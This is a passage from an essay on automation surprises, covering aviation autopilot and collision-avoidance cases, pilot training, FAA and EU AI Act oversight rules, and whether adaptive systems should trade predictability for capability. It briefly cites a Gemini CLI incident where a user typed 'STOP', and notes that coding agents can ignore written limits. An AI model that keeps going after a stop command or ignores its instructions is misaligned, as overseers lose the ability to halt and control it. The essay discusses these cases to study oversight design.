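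The avoidance system gives two crews opposite instructions, and each crew's safety depends on the other crew following its own. A pilot who overrules the system makes the aircraft less predictable to everyone else. Feary and Roth report that ten years later crews still sometimes chose the controller's instruction over the system's, and that in some cases they were right to. Directability and mutual predictability can conflict, and a designer may have to decide which matters more in a given situation.

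### Practising for surprises

Training helps later in the sequence, after the operator has noticed something odd. Landman and colleagues had already shown in an earlier experiment that surprise can badly disrupt a practised stall recovery. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), they trained two small groups of pilots to handle control problems in a simulated aircraft that was mostly unfamiliar to them. One group practised on predictable, similar problems, while the other practised on varied problems without knowing what was coming. When both groups later faced a new problem by surprise, the group that had practised on varied problems handled it better.

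This fits Casner's finding that pilots did worse when an emergency did not look like the training exercise. If instructors announce every exercise, pilots practise the response but not recognising when to use it. Varying the exercises fixes this without adding many hours, though instructors need more scenarios and have to stop pilots from telling each other what to expect. The experiment was small, involved an aircraft that was hard to control rather than a confusing autopilot, and did not establish how long the benefit lasts.

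Recognition is a problem with autopilots as well. Meyer and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Dehais and Peysakhovich in which pilots only had to select a lower speed to resolve a conflict with the automation, but most got stuck. Their eyes moved around the cockpit more than usual but rested on fewer things long enough to take them in, and many kept switching the autopilot off and on. A general habit of pausing and looking again, like the one KLM's pilots learned, might help with this, though teaching pilots more facts about the autopilot probably would not, at least in the moment.

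Airlines cannot solve the whole problem with training. The 2013 PARC/CAST report found that errors in programming flight computers occurred "across age groups and cultures" and that training had not completely removed them. De Boer and Hurts concluded from their Dutch survey that pilots' initial training was not enough to prevent surprises, and that the complexity of the cockpit mattered more than differences between pilots. A survey is weak evidence about causes, but Degani and Heymann's altitude capture case supports the same conclusion, because training could not make up for what the display left out.

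### What the rules require

American law has required predictable cockpit equipment since 2013. The FAA's rule 14 CFR 25.1302 requires the "operationally-relevant behavior" of the systems that crews use to fly large aircraft to be "predictable and unambiguous". Crews must also be able to intervene in a way that suits the task, and the equipment must, as far as practicable, help them manage errors that manufacturers can reasonably expect. The rule is written for qualified pilots trained on the equipment. This is sensible, but it means a manufacturer could answer a complaint about design by promising more training.

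A manufacturer can show compliance by pointing to similar equipment that the FAA has already approved, describing or analysing the design, having pilots evaluate it in a mock-up or simulator, or testing it in an aircraft. The FAA's guidance calls for closer scrutiny of designs that are new, complex or closely connected with other systems. A system does not have to reach a set score to count as predictable, so much depends on which situations the manufacturer decides to try.

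It also depends on what the manufacturer assumes about pilots. If an assessor believes that crews will deal with a fault promptly, the assessor can class the fault as less serious, and the rules then allow it to happen more often. The arithmetic is

accident rate = (rate of the fault) × (share of crews who fail to recover)

The rate of accidents from a fault is the rate of the fault multiplied by the share of crews who fail to recover from it, so an assessor who underestimates that share will underestimate the accident rate by the same factor. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. If one crew in 10,000 fails to recover, the fault causes an accident once in a billion hours, which is about the maximum rate regulators allow for a catastrophe. If two crews in three fail, it causes one every 150,000 hours. Two of the three crews who faced the MCAS fault crashed, though three crews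 are far too few to estimate a rate.

In its 2019 report on the 737 MAX, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a fault might set off when they estimate how pilots will respond. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, which is close to a legal definition of an indirect mode change. The FAA often lets a manufacturer's own staff approve parts of a design, but under the act it must first check the assumptions about human behaviour behind any critical design feature.

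Checking those assumptions is still difficult. Feary and Roth point out that assessors tend to be optimistic about how well people will perform, and often add up the risks of separate parts when the danger comes from how the parts interact. Boeing knew about the type of altimeter fault in the Amsterdam crash but had not considered it a safety hazard. An assessor who looked only at the altimeter could easily have agreed, because the aircraft had a second one.

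Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a "high-risk" AI system effectively while it is in use. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and deciding who gets public benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it. The article does not separately require that anyone be able to predict what the system will do next.

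As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category. Article 14 therefore does not cover the systems behind most of the surprises in this literature.

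A stop button also doesn't guarantee safety. The Interflug captain could have disconnected the autopilot at any time, and the Gemini CLI user did type "STOP". The ability to intervene is useful only if the overseer can tell when to use it and the system responds predictably.

### Adaptive or predictable?

The most capable systems are often the hardest to predict, because they adjust to circumstances in ways nobody has listed. There is a good case for accepting this unpredictability. Adaptive automation shifts work between a person and a machine as conditions change, such as by taking over a task when the person is busy. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. A lower workload should leave an operator more time to notice a surprise. A fixed system can also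 be predictable and wrong, like a cruise control that does not respond to stopped cars when driving above 65 mph.

Klein and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that an agent that adapts to its user becomes harder to predict, and that the user may then be reluctant to adapt to it. If a car learns that its driver likes to brake late while the driver is learning how early the car brakes, each is using the other's past behaviour as a guide while also causing that behaviour to change. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that learned systems intensify the old problems of automation without changing their basic form. For example, the user of any heating system needs to know when it will turn on, but this is harder to find out when a neural network runs it.

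Whether predictability is worth a loss of capability depends largely on how many failures a supervisor would catch. Imagine three systems that each do 10,000 tasks:

| System | Failures | Caught by the supervisor | Left uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and predictable | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| More capable, harder to predict | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Far more capable, impossible to predict | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second system fails half as often as the first but does more harm, because its supervisor misses half of its failures. The third is the safest, even though its supervisor contributes nothing. The numbers are invented, but people who want more capable automation tend to expect something like the third system, while people who want predictability worry about getting the second.

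Vaccaro and colleagues' results partly support the first group. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, so adding a person to a good system can lower its performance. But these experiments used measurable tasks, and they provide little evidence about rare failures with severe consequences, where a single intervention may justify employing a supervisor for a whole career. Feary and Roth give the example of the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a tsunami cut off the plant's power and none of the written procedures applied. The operators used car batteries to restore some of their instruments. No designer had planned for this, and an automatic system without power could not have done it.

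Designers can make automation more predictable by restricting where it works. Feary and Roth note that automation has been very successful in well-understood, controlled settings, such as driverless train lines. A train on a closed track meets few situations that its designers did not foresee. A driverless car restricted to a mapped area gets some of the same benefit, but it can't go everywhere.

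Another option is to put a capable system inside simple limits that it cannot change. An aircraft's computer might choose any path between two altitudes set by the pilot, and a coding agent might work freely on a copy of the files. The supervisor could not predict each action but could predict the worst result. This works only if ordinary software enforces the limits, because an agent can ignore written instructions, which Yan found people relying on. Somebody must also know in advance which limits matter. That is fairly easy for a folder of files, but the safe limits for an aircraft in trouble may change from one minute to the next.
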